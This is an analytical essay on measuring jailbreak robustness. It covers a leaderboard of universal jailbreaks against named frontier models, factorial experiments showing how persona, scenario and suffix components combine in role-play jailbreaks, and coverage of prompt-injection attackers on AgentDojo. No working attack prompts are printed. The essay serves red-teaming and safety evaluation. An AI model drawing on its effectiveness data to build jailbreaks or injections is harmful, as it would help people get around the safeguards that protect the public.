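The 23.6% also depends on how the team chose the responses to label. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3, the team picked roughly equal numbers that the judges had passed and failed. Of the 206 failed responses from these two models, 58 (28%) were really successes. In a test where the judges failed most responses, they would miss a larger share of the real successes. If they passed only 20% of responses, and the same shares of passes and failures were wrong, they would miss more than half.

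The team also relabelled the 84 responses on which people and judges disagreed, without showing reviewers the earlier verdicts. This reduced the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. But the team didn't recheck any responses on which people and judges agreed, so the review could only make the judges look more accurate.

Judge errors are a less likely explanation for a result of zero. The team labelled 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two older models with very few recorded successes, and found no real successes after review. It did not do the same for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

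### What the two searches found

The table shows how many variants were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain.

| Model | Random search (1,000 variants) | Expert's choices (500 variants) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold. Because the expert's pool was half the size, comparing percentages is fairer, and these differ by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

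Only the random results can be extrapolated to the whole space. If about 6.3% of the 10^8 variants work on Grok 4.5, the space contains roughly 6 million universal jailbreaks for that model, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 8 million. The expert's 77% comes from one person's choices, and another expert might have done much better or worse.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Gleave attributes this partly to developers starting with biology and having had longer to improve their safeguards there. The control runs are consistent with this explanation. Gemini's service blocked 97% to 100% of the plain biology requests before the model generated anything, but at most 3% of the plain requests in any other domain. Grok's service blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and few in other domains.

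Claude's service blocked every plain request in all five domains. If its filter also stopped most of the jailbroken prompts, the test shows little about how the model itself would respond to those combinations.

The results also depend on the model version. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number on Grok 4.5 was similar or higher.

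### What 1,000 random variants cover

How much of the space the sample covered depends on what a team counts. Each core strategy received about 1,000/23 = 43.5 random variants. If a setting of the other components has probability 1/k on each draw, the chance that a given strategy appears with it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/k)^43.5.

The transformation has 18 settings and the follow-up has seven, counting "none" as a setting. If "none" is as likely as any other setting, the expected coverage is as follows.

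| Combination | Number possible | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and follow-up | 161 | 99.9% |
| Strategy and transformation | 414 | 92% |
| Strategy, transformation and follow-up | 2,898 | 29% |
| Complete variants | Over 100 million | At most 0.001% |

The sample thus tests nearly all of these pairs but fewer than a third of the triples. Each variant contains only one triple, so no choice of 1,000 variants could have covered more than 35% of them, and random selection lowered triple coverage only slightly.

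Coverage of strategy-transformation pairs depends on the assumption about "none". If the program had left out the transformation half of the time, coverage would be about 74% instead of 92%.

Coverage of the augmentations depends on how many each variant contains. With 23 core strategies and 210 possible pairs of augmentations, there are 4,830 ways to combine a strategy with a pair. If each variant had exactly three augmentations, the sample would cover about 46% of these combinations. If each augmentation instead had a 50% chance of being included, the sample would cover practically all of them, but that isn't necessarily better. The average variant would contain ten or eleven augmentations, and any of the others could mask a pair's effect or cause an effect that seems to come from the pair.

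The average strategy-transformation pair appears in only 2.4 random variants, so most of the ways to word each pair remain untested.

### What zero hits leave open

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random variants limits how common they can be. If a share p of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the true share is no higher than about 0.3%. In a space of 10^8 variants, that still allows up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

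The limit is a sixth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate and about a twentieth of Grok 4.5's, so it is low enough to show a real difference between the models.

The calculation also assumes that the funnel detects every universal jailbreak it tests. If it detected only half of them, the limit would double to 0.6%. The team ran the first stage for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level of reasoning, which makes a miss less likely because, as Timm and colleagues report, models are generally easier to jailbreak with less reasoning.

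Working variants might also be concentrated in one small part of the space. Suppose one particular combination of strategy, transformation and follow-up always broke a model, whatever the augmentations. Variants with that combination would make up 1 in 2,898 of the space, or about 35,000 out of 10^8, but the random sample would have a 71% chance of containing none of them.

The expert's 500 failures are further evidence of robustness, especially because the same variants often succeeded on the two weaker models. But they can't be added to the 1,000 in the calculation, because the expert didn't choose the variants at random.

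### Measuring what each technique adds

To see why the expert did better, Timm and colleagues calculated the marginal lift of each primitive from the random sample:

marginal lift = success rate of variants with the primitive − success rate of variants without it.

Random selection also makes it easier to estimate each primitive's effect. An expert who likes a certain persona may always combine it with a good follow-up, which would make the persona seem more effective than it is. In the random sample, each primitive appears with a mixture of others, so the difference in success rate between combinations with and without it is a fair estimate of its average effect.

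The five primitives that the expert favoured most relative to random selection all had positive lift. Five that the random search included but the expert left out had negligible or negative lift. Much of the expert's advantage could therefore have come from avoiding techniques that do nothing or make an attack worse.

Marginal lift is an average, so it can be low for a technique that works only with certain others. If an augmentation adds 20 percentage points with one of the 23 core strategies and nothing with the rest, its marginal lift is 20/23, or about 0.9 points. A red team that dropped techniques with low lift would lose a combination that works well. Finding such cases requires measuring interactions between techniques. Lift also varies with the target. Timm and colleagues show three techniques that raised success rates across models and domains, and three others with mixed effects.

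Gleave says in the interview that many of the best techniques resemble social engineering, and that stacking them makes them work. The leaderboard's sample is not a good test of whether stacking matters, because it contains very few simple attacks. Only about 8 of the 1,000 random variants would have neither a transformation nor a follow-up, and most of those probably include augmentations.

### Did the expert find new weaknesses?

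Timm and colleagues also compared the two searches' average success rates across ten model-domain pairs (Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five domains). The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means that both searches ranked the ten pairs in the same order. They conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses the random search had already exposed and did not find different kinds of vulnerability.

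This conclusion is plausible for domains. If a team only wants to know where a model's safeguards are weakest, a low-effort random search seems to give much the same answer as an expert. But the correlation is based on only ten points, and a standard calculation gives it a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.98.

The evidence is much weaker for techniques. Suppose the random search succeeded only with personas and the expert only with encodings. If a developer had protected chemistry better than cyber, both searches would still do worse in chemistry, and the correlation could be just as high. A better test would compare which techniques, or pairs of techniques, succeeded in each pool.

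The expert also had little opportunity to find a new kind of weakness, because both searches used the same 67 primitives and divided their variants evenly among the same core strategies. An expert free to invent techniques, or to concentrate on the most promising strategy, might have found something different. Gleave credits human experts with recognising patterns that generalise, which fits the finding that the expert's jailbreaks worked in more domains.

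### The cost of finding a jailbreak

The leaderboard ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to find one universal jailbreak. The simplest version of this measure divides the amount spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000.

Timm and colleagues also developed a more elaborate estimate. They imagine an attacker who tests candidates in random order, screens each on 8 attacker goals, and runs those that pass on many more until one proves reliable. The estimated cost is the product of four quantities:

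cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor.

An attacker needs 103 attempts to test whether a candidate's success rate exceeds 75%. With that many attempts, the chance of accepting a candidate whose true rate is exactly 75% is about 5%, and the chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85% is 80%. With screening, the attacker makes all 103 attempts only when a candidate passes the first eight. If 10% of candidates pass, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate.

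By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Both ranges exclude biology. Without screening, it costs $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

The dollar figures for a single domain can differ greatly between methods. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber on Grok 4.5, apparently from the simple average, while the more elaborate method gives $206. The announcement says these figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not a market price.

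### Counting near-duplicates

The redundancy factor accounts for similarity between jailbreaks, since ten variants of one idea are less impressive than ten based on different ideas. Timm and colleagues define the overlap of two variants as the number of primitives they share divided by the number of distinct primitives across both, ignoring any that every variant contains. If two variants have three primitives each and share two, their overlap is 2/4 = 0.5.

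Each variant also gets a weight, which is its estimated chance of passing both the screen and the full test. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is then

N = (sum of weights)² / (sum over all pairs u, v of w_u × w_v × overlap of u and v),

where the pairs include each variant with itself, at an overlap of 1. For two variants with weights of 1 and an overlap of 0.5, this is 2² / (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.33. Without the overlap it would be 2. The redundancy factor is the ratio of the two, 1.5, so the similarity raises the estimated cost by half.

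The effective number of jailbreaks grows very slowly when they overlap. If there are n equally weighted variants and each pair overlaps by r, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which cannot exceed 1/r. With an overlap of only 0.1, 63 variants count as 8.8 and 385 count as 9.8, so a red team could find six times as many jailbreaks and add only one to its effective number.

This correction to the raw count is useful, but it doesn't identify why the variants work. Suppose two variants have five primitives each and share only one, a core strategy that is the sole reason both succeed. Their overlap is 1/9, so they count as 1.8 jailbreaks, even though they exploit the same weakness.

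Redundancy also may not belong in the cost. Timm and colleagues argue that scattered jailbreaks are easier to find than the same number of near-duplicates. But the attacker they describe draws candidates uniformly at random, so if 63 in 1,000 work, finding one takes about 16 draws on average, whether the 63 are nearly identical or completely different. Redundancy would matter more to an attacker with a different set of techniques, who might lack the one that 63 near-duplicates share. It also matters to the developer, who could perhaps stop all the near-duplicates with a single fix.

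### What the $14,200 bound means

When no universal jailbreaks are found for a model and domain, the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues instead use the highest success rate consistent with finding none, by the same reasoning that gives the 0.3% limit. This gives a cost of more than $14,200, which they interpret as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

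That interpretation is too strong, because the formula estimates an average. If exactly 0.3% of variants worked, attackers would test about 330 candidates on average to find one that worked, but one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 35.

The bound is also the same for every model and domain without a hit, with or without screening, even though the models' prices differ and screening reduces the number of attempts. It therefore looks like a common ceiling rather than a separate measurement for each model. It can't show, for example, whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether biology is as well protected on Grok 4.5 as on Claude.

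The estimate applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches this pool in this way. Someone who picks better combinations, adapts to refusals or knows a technique outside the 67 might spend far less.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the main settings, Grok 4.5 always remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90% lowered the estimated cost, even though jailbreaks that reliable should be harder to find. This happened mainly because the number of attempts needed to confirm a candidate fell from 142 to 25.

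### Attacks the test left out

Timm and colleagues excluded dynamic attacks because each one requires a search against the live model, which is practical for a few prompts but not for 1,500 variants and hundreds of attacker goals. They acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that passed.

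Other tests suggest that persistence makes a large difference. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, that the institute's testers eventually jailbroke every system they examined. On one system, they needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Gleave estimates in the interview that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-protected commercial models.

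The expert's pool partly substitutes for dynamic attacks. The expert fixed all 500 variants in advance, so they were static, but the expert had already learned from earlier attacks what works. The high success rates on Grok and Gemini show how much that experience can help, even though nobody tuned the variants to a particular model.

Limiting each variant to one transformation keeps prompts readable, but it excludes all 17 × 16 = 272 ways to apply two different transformations in order, and these may be important attacks. The limit may also become harder to justify as models improve, because a capable model might decode a doubly disguised request that a simpler filter cannot.

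How the team delivered the attacks may have further narrowed coverage. The taxonomy lists several places where an attacker can put text, including the system prompt, earlier conversation turns and the results of software tools. But Timm and colleagues state that they sent each variant as a single user message, sometimes with follow-ups. If so, the test gives little evidence of whether the same techniques work better in the other places.

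The first version of the leaderboard did not include open-weight models either. Gleave says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one, and that it is still working out a fair standard for them.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI uses the same 67 primitives to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet this standard, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of these types reliably gets harmful help from a model. The standard covers the five domains in the test.

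One confirmed universal jailbreak is enough to fail a model, but a pass doesn't show whether the model would resist combinations that nobody tried. FAR.AI therefore describes a pass as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and treats failure as proof of inadequate security.

Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations as well as individual techniques, and turn each jailbreak a red team finds into a template for later tests. They also recommend several layers of safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, so that an attack that gets past one layer may still fail at the next.

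### Newer models and developers' responses

Two later projects test newer models but measure something different. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. For chemical misuse, this is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because a model could fail one attempt in twenty and still have no universal jailbreaks if the failures were scattered across many variants and goals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect result on FAR.AI's test.

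FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Gleave says developers have reacted very differently to FAR.AI's jailbreak reports in general. One replied that a jailbreak FAR.AI considered severe was not on its roadmap, while another gave a similar finding its highest priority. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute part of the problem to opaque internal assessments by companies that have an incentive to downplay what researchers find. They add that confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from publishing vulnerabilities, which makes it harder for other red teams to add new techniques to their catalogues.

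## Experiments on how techniques interact

A jailbreak that combines a persona with an encoding may succeed because one of them was enough by itself, because their separate effects added up, or because each made the other more effective. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the combination's success rate, or from FAR.AI's marginal lift, which averages a technique's effect over whatever accompanied it. They can tell from a factorial experiment, which tests requests with no technique, with each technique alone and with every combination of techniques.

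### How a factorial experiment works

The smallest factorial experiment has four conditions: the plain request, the request with technique A, the request with technique B, and the request with both. The tester sends the same requests to the same model in all four conditions and judges the responses in the same way. Let the success rates be p₀, p_A, p_B and p_AB. If A adds the same number of percentage points whether or not B is present, the rate for both will be p_A + p_B − p₀. The interaction is the gap between the actual rate and this prediction:

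interaction = p_AB − p_A − p_B + p₀.

The formula can be rearranged as (p_AB − p_B) − (p_A − p₀), which is A's effect with B present minus A's effect with B absent. It uses all four rates, so a team that skips any condition can't calculate it. Recorded attacks such as those in *Guarding the Guardrails* are a poor substitute for testing all four conditions, because the attackers chose which techniques to combine and which tasks to use them on.

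Statisticians developed the factorial design for agricultural research, and medical researchers later adopted it. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trial of two kinds of text message for people trying to stop smoking. About 41% of those who got neither kind reported not smoking. The rate was 43% with either kind alone but only 31% with both. If the separate effects had simply added, the rate with both would have been 45%, so the interaction was −14 percentage points. Researchers who tested each kind only by itself would have had reason to recommend sending both.

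Testing three techniques requires eight conditions. Testers can measure each pair's interaction twice, once with the third technique and once without it. The difference between the two results is the three-way interaction.

### Why the sign depends on the scale

Suppose a model gives harmful help on 2% of plain requests, 10% with technique A, 20% with technique B and 45% with both. Adding each technique's increase in percentage points to the baseline predicts 2 + 8 + 18 = 28% for the pair, so the two seem much stronger together than their separate effects would suggest.

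Many statisticians would analyse the same data in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 0.020 for the plain request, 0.111 with A and 0.25 with B, so A multiplies the odds by 5.4 and B multiplies them by 12.25. If both multipliers applied together, the odds would be 0.020 × 5.4 × 12.25, or about 1.36, which is a success rate of 58%. The actual rate is 45%, so by this measure the pair seems less effective than we would expect from the separate effects of A and B. This method uses what is called the log-odds scale, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms.

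Percentage points suit a reader who wants to know how many extra harmful responses a combination produces. Log-odds are more natural if each technique pushes the model towards a threshold at which it stops refusing. A push then changes few outcomes when the model refuses almost everything, and many when it is near the threshold. Suppose two techniques each multiply the odds of success by five, starting from a success rate of 1%. Each alone gives 4.8% and both together give 20%, whereas adding their separate effects predicts 8.6%. The interaction is nearly 12 percentage points, even though neither technique changes the other's effect on the odds.

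A team that claims synergy therefore has to state which scale it used, and if it publishes all four rates, readers can check the other scale. A result is more convincing when both scales agree, as they do for the text messages, where the prediction is also 45% on the log-odds scale.

### A persona, a scenario and a suffix

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran the most detailed factorial experiment on jailbreaks in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, which tells the model who it is, a scenario, which presents the request as part of a situation, and a suffix, which sets the task and the rules for the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these parts without changing the wording or order of the parts they kept.

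The experiments tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3) on 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests. A response counted as harmful compliance only if it gave concrete help towards a harmful goal. The table shows the average rates for the first three models.

| Parts present | Harmful compliance |
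|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Suffix | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

Adding up the three separate effects predicts about 36% for the complete prompt, less than half the actual rate. Removing one part at a time from the complete prompt overstates their combined effect. Removing the persona lowers the rate by 14 points, and removing the scenario or the suffix lowers it by 29 or 30. These losses add up to 73 points, but removing all three parts together lowers the rate by only 66.

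The same rates give the interaction for each pair, in percentage points.

| Pair | Third part absent | Third part present |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and suffix | +34.0 | −3.5 |
| Persona and scenario | +27.4 | −10.1 |
| Persona and suffix | +20.7 | −16.8 |

Each pair of components had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects when the third component was absent, and a smaller one when the third was present. The interactions have the same signs in log-odds, although that calculation is rough because it uses averages over different models. For the scenario and suffix without a persona, adding the effects in log-odds predicts 35%, still far below the actual 66%.

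Across all four models, Chowdhury and colleagues report a scenario-suffix interaction of +35.0 points without a persona and −9.2 with one. A red team that measured this pair only without a persona would have misjudged how the two techniques interact when a persona is added.

Much of the −9.2 comes from Qwen3. The difference between the three-model and four-model averages implies an interaction of about −26 points for Qwen3 when the persona is present. Qwen3 complied with about 92% of requests under the complete prompt, so the additive prediction must have been about 118%. Compliance cannot exceed 100%, so the interaction had to be negative regardless of how the parts of the prompt affected each other.

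The researchers found some separate evidence that the persona matters by changing the models' internal activity. Just before each answer began, they shifted the activity towards its average for prompts without the scenario. When the prompt had no persona, this lowered harmful compliance in all four models, by between 13 and 72 percentage points. With a persona, the reduction was 68 points in Gemma 2 but 14 or less in the others, and Qwen3 hardly changed. The method isn't specific to harmful requests, since without a persona it also made Gemma 2 refuse 87 percentage points more of the harmless ones.

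### What uncertain labels do to the result

Language models labelled each response as harmful compliance, refusal or other. They marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses (16%) as uncertain, including 8,001 labelled as compliance. People had not checked a representative sample of the labels, so the researchers calculated how much the measured interactions could change if the doubtful labels were wrong in the way most damaging to the results.

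| Scenario-suffix interaction | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | +35.0 | −9.2 |
| 95% sampling interval | +32.9 to +37.0 | −11.4 to −6.9 |
| Range if any "other" label could be compliance | +11.4 to +51.8 | −41.8 to +12.4 |
| Range if uncertain labels could change too | −10.2 to +64.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

The ranges are wide because an interaction combines four rates, and the uncertainty in each adds to the total. If 10% of the labels in every condition could change, the range would be 10 points wide for a single success rate and 40 points wide for the interaction. Testing more requests would narrow the sampling interval but not these ranges.

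The ranges are worst cases, not estimates of the actual error. For the true interaction to be zero instead of +35.0, the judges would have to overcount compliance when the scenario and suffix appear together and undercount it when they appear separately. Random mistakes wouldn't produce that pattern, but systematic ones might, because the suffix changes the form of the answers and could make them easier or harder to judge. The positive interaction without a persona is therefore probably real. The negative one with a persona is much less certain, because it could disappear even if only the "other" labels were wrong.

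How effective a combination appears also depends on which outcome is measured. The models refused about 24% of requests whether a scenario was combined with a persona or a suffix, but the rate of harmful compliance was 50.5% with the persona and 65.8% with the suffix. Counting only refusals would have made the two pairs look equally effective.

### Most pairs of simple techniques do not help

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their components to fit together. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead combined twelve simple techniques, such as translation and role-play. They tested all 132 ordered pairs of different techniques with 520 harmful requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. For each pair, a language model rewrote the request using one technique and then rewrote the result using the other.

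Most pairs of techniques did no better than the more effective technique alone. Some did worse, and only a small fraction did better. Which pairs helped depended heavily on the model.

Sometimes the second rewrite removed the first technique. Bugnot and colleagues therefore used automated classifiers to check that both techniques were still in the prompt, and counted a pair as successful only if they were. The classifiers were about 92% accurate on 266 hand-labelled prompts. Red teams that chain techniques automatically need a similar check, or they may count a pair as covered when only one technique reached the model.

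Bugnot and colleagues call a pair synergistic if it beats its better member, but a synergistic pair can still have a negative interaction. With the earlier rates of 2%, 10% and 20%, a pair that succeeded 25% of the time would beat the better technique but fall short of the additive prediction of 28%. When one technique backfires, a pair can have a positive interaction without being synergistic. If the plain request succeeds 10% of the time, A 5% and B 20%, a pair that succeeds 18% of the time is above the additive prediction of 15% but worse than B alone. An attacker would care most about whether the pair beats its better member, while a researcher trying to predict untested combinations needs to know the interaction.

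The definition of success also favours some pairs. It compares a pair's success rate on only the requests where both techniques survived the rewriting with each technique's rate on all 520 requests. If techniques survive more often on requests that are easier to jailbreak, a pair can seem better than its parts even if the two have no joint effect.

### Interactions between harmless instructions

Ordinary instructions can also have different effects when combined. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested whether routine instructions make models write worse code. They varied the output format (free, JSON or XML), the persona (none, a developer or a senior expert) and the urgency (none, moderate or extreme). They ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models, for a total of 22,140 tests.

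For each of the eight combinations that used all three kinds of instruction, they calculated

I = actual score − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect),

where each effect comes from testing that instruction alone. On GPT-4o-mini, all eight values were negative, with an average of −7.6 points. The largest gap was −12.2 points, for JSON with the expert persona and moderate urgency, where the additive prediction was 85.4% and the actual score was 73.2%. The average was −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1, so the newer models showed little sign of the problem.

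The combinations hardly lowered the score compared with a plain prompt, although Jadhav and colleagues describe the negative values as degradation. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with no extra instructions, only one problem more than with the worst combination, and six of the eight combinations beat the plain prompt. Some instructions had raised the score when used alone, but those gains did not add up when the instructions were combined.

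The eight negative results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they share a baseline. When expanded, the formula adds the baseline score twice, so an unusually low baseline lowers all eight values. If GPT-4o-mini had solved about six more problems with the plain prompt, the average interaction would have been zero. The significance tests compare pairs of conditions and don't test whether the interaction differs from zero.

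The reasoning model o3-mini solved only 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt but between 77% and 92% in every other condition. Single instructions raised its score by 20 to 30 points, so adding three such effects to the baseline would predict a score of about 120% or more. Jadhav and colleagues therefore left o3-mini out of the interaction analysis.

They call I a three-way interaction, but it is the whole gap between the combination and the sum of its parts, including the interactions between pairs. In the role-play data, the two quantities have opposite signs. Calculated in the same way, I for the complete role-play prompt is about +45 points, because 80.2% is far above the 36% that the separate parts predict. The three-way interaction is −3.5 − 34.0 = −37.5 points, which means the complete prompt was less effective than its pairs suggested.

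A technique can also have no average effect because it works in opposite directions in different contexts. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether manipulative phrasing makes models accept a user's wrong answer to a harmless quiz question. It combined four styles of pressure with two system prompts, one asking for truthfulness and one for agreeableness, in 2 × 2⁴ = 32 conditions.

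One style pressed the model to treat the user's account of reality as true. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, its average effect was small and not statistically significant, so measuring marginal lift would miss how much the effect depended on the system prompt. The reported interaction implies that the style multiplied the odds of the model giving in by about 3.6 under the truthful system prompt and by about 0.4 under the agreeable one.

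In the three smaller open Qwen3 models, none of the four interactions between the system prompt and a style of pressure had a statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in. However, An and colleagues estimated only these four of the 26 possible interactions among the five factors. They didn't estimate whether two styles of pressure reinforce each other, which is the closest parallel to combining jailbreak techniques.

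### What it costs to measure an interaction

Measuring an interaction takes far more attempts than measuring the average effect of one technique. Every attempt in a factorial experiment helps measure each technique's average effect, because half of the conditions include the technique and half don't. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate has more random error.

Suppose success rates are near 50%, attempts are independent, and a team wants a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points. The team needs about 1,540 attempts to estimate an average effect, 6,150 for a two-way interaction and 24,600 for a three-way interaction. The number quadruples with each technique added to the interaction.

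Statisticians have argued about how hard interactions are to detect since 1935, when Jerzy Neyman called interactions between two factors "practically undetectable". Walwyn and colleagues respond that the difficulty depends on how an interaction is defined. Frank Yates, who helped develop the factorial design, defined it as half the difference between the two effects, which gives it the same margin of error as an average effect. But this doesn't make an interaction easier to detect, because the interaction is halved too, from 10 points to 5, for example. Yates's better argument was that no other design measures interactions at all, so an experimenter who varies one factor and guesses the rest is ignoring them.

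The number of attempts needed grows quickly with the size of the catalogue. Twenty techniques form 190 pairs, and adding the 20 single techniques and the plain request makes 211 conditions. At about 1,540 attempts per condition, a team would need around 325,000 attempts to test one model. Using the same requests in every condition can reduce this number, because differences in difficulty between requests partly cancel out.

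Another way to save money is to run only some of the combinations. Walwyn and colleagues describe an experiment on feedback to clinicians that tested six changes with 32 of the 64 possible combinations. The drawback is that some effects become impossible to tell apart, as each three-way interaction was from another in that experiment. This is acceptable if interactions among three or more techniques are small, but the −37.5 points in the role-play experiment suggest that red teams can't safely assume so.

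Very low success rates cause a further problem, which more attempts only partly solve. If two techniques each fail in all 100 attempts, either could still have a true success rate of up to 3%. The additive prediction for the pair could therefore be as high as 6%, so five successes in 100 attempts with both would not demonstrate a joint effect. The log-odds calculation is impossible when an observed rate is zero. It is therefore hardest to prove that a combination exceeds the combined effect of its parts on well-defended models, where surprising combinations would matter most.

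### What counts as an emergent combination

Red teams could reasonably call a combination of techniques emergent if it succeeds more often than every smaller combination of its parts, and more often than those smaller combinations predict in both percentage points and log-odds. Requiring both scales excludes cases like the invented pair that succeeded 45% of the time, which exceeded the additive prediction but not the log-odds one.

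To show that a combination is emergent, a team has to:

- test every smaller combination, including the plain request, on the same model with the same requests and judge
- check that every technique is still present in the final prompt
- show that the gap is larger than sampling and labelling errors could explain
- repeat the result with new requests and new wordings.

New wordings are necessary because, as Maple and colleagues argue, one setting of an attack can't represent all the others.

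A red team that finds a working combination of techniques without testing each one separately has found a vulnerability, but it hasn't shown that separate tests would have missed it. The combination isn't emergent merely because nobody had tried it before. An untested combination might be emergent, but it might also be ordinary or not work at all.

In the three-model averages, the scenario and suffix together meet the numerical part of the definition, but the uncertain labels leave the case incomplete. Their success rate of 65.8% is well above the 26.4% for the better part alone and above both predictions, 32% and 35%. The complete prompt has the highest success rate, 80.2%, but does not qualify because that rate is below both predictions from its pairs, 118% in percentage points and 95% in log-odds. A team that had tested only single parts would have badly underestimated the complete prompt,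 but full two-way coverage would have been enough to reveal the danger.

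## Counting the techniques that succeed and estimating the rest

Factorial experiments can show why a combination works, but they require too many trials to run on a whole catalogue. Success coverage, the share of listed techniques that have worked at least once against a given model, is easier to measure because a red team can calculate it from attacks it has already run. The number of techniques that worked only once or twice also gives some indication of how many other successful techniques the team has yet to find.

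### How AutoPI measures success coverage

The most detailed example comes from prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis built a red-teaming program, AutoPI, in which a language model writes an attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques in their taxonomy and then revises the attacks that fail. They compared it with three other automated attackers on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies collected in advance. Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding attacks that work. AutoDojo has a language model improve its attacks step by step.

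After the run, the researchers labelled every successful attack using three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5. They gave each call only the text of the attack, without the name of the program that wrote it or the intended technique. They counted a technique if at least two of the three calls found it. Withholding the intended technique mattered because attacks often didn't contain it. Of 132 successes from AutoPI's first pass through the taxonomy, only 103 (78%) did.

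| Attacker | Techniques that succeeded | Sub-techniques that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, revising one standard attack | 20 of 34 | 35 of 132 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 | no overall figure |

The last column compares the attackers using roughly equal amounts of computing. The coverage figures come from longer runs in which the three rivals used more than an equal share of computing, so that difference doesn't favour AutoPI. However, the labelling model's safety filter blocked some calls, which removed 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the count. AutoDojo has no overall success rate because it skips the hardest of the four groups of tasks.

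Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search but used a third fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The second version of AutoPI ignores the taxonomy and only revises the attack that comes with the benchmark, which makes it the unguided comparison missing from the researchers' earlier work. With the same 529 attempts per scenario, it also broke more scenarios than the full search (67.0% against 42.9%) but covered 11 fewer techniques.

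Of the 34 techniques in the taxonomy, 25 succeeded for both AutoPI and its rivals, six only for AutoPI, and three only for its rivals. Every technique therefore broke this model in at least one scenario, but a red team using only PIMiner would have reported 65% success coverage. Success coverage is thus a minimum for the share of techniques that can work, and it depends on the attacker as well as the model.

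### Comparing attackers at equal sample size

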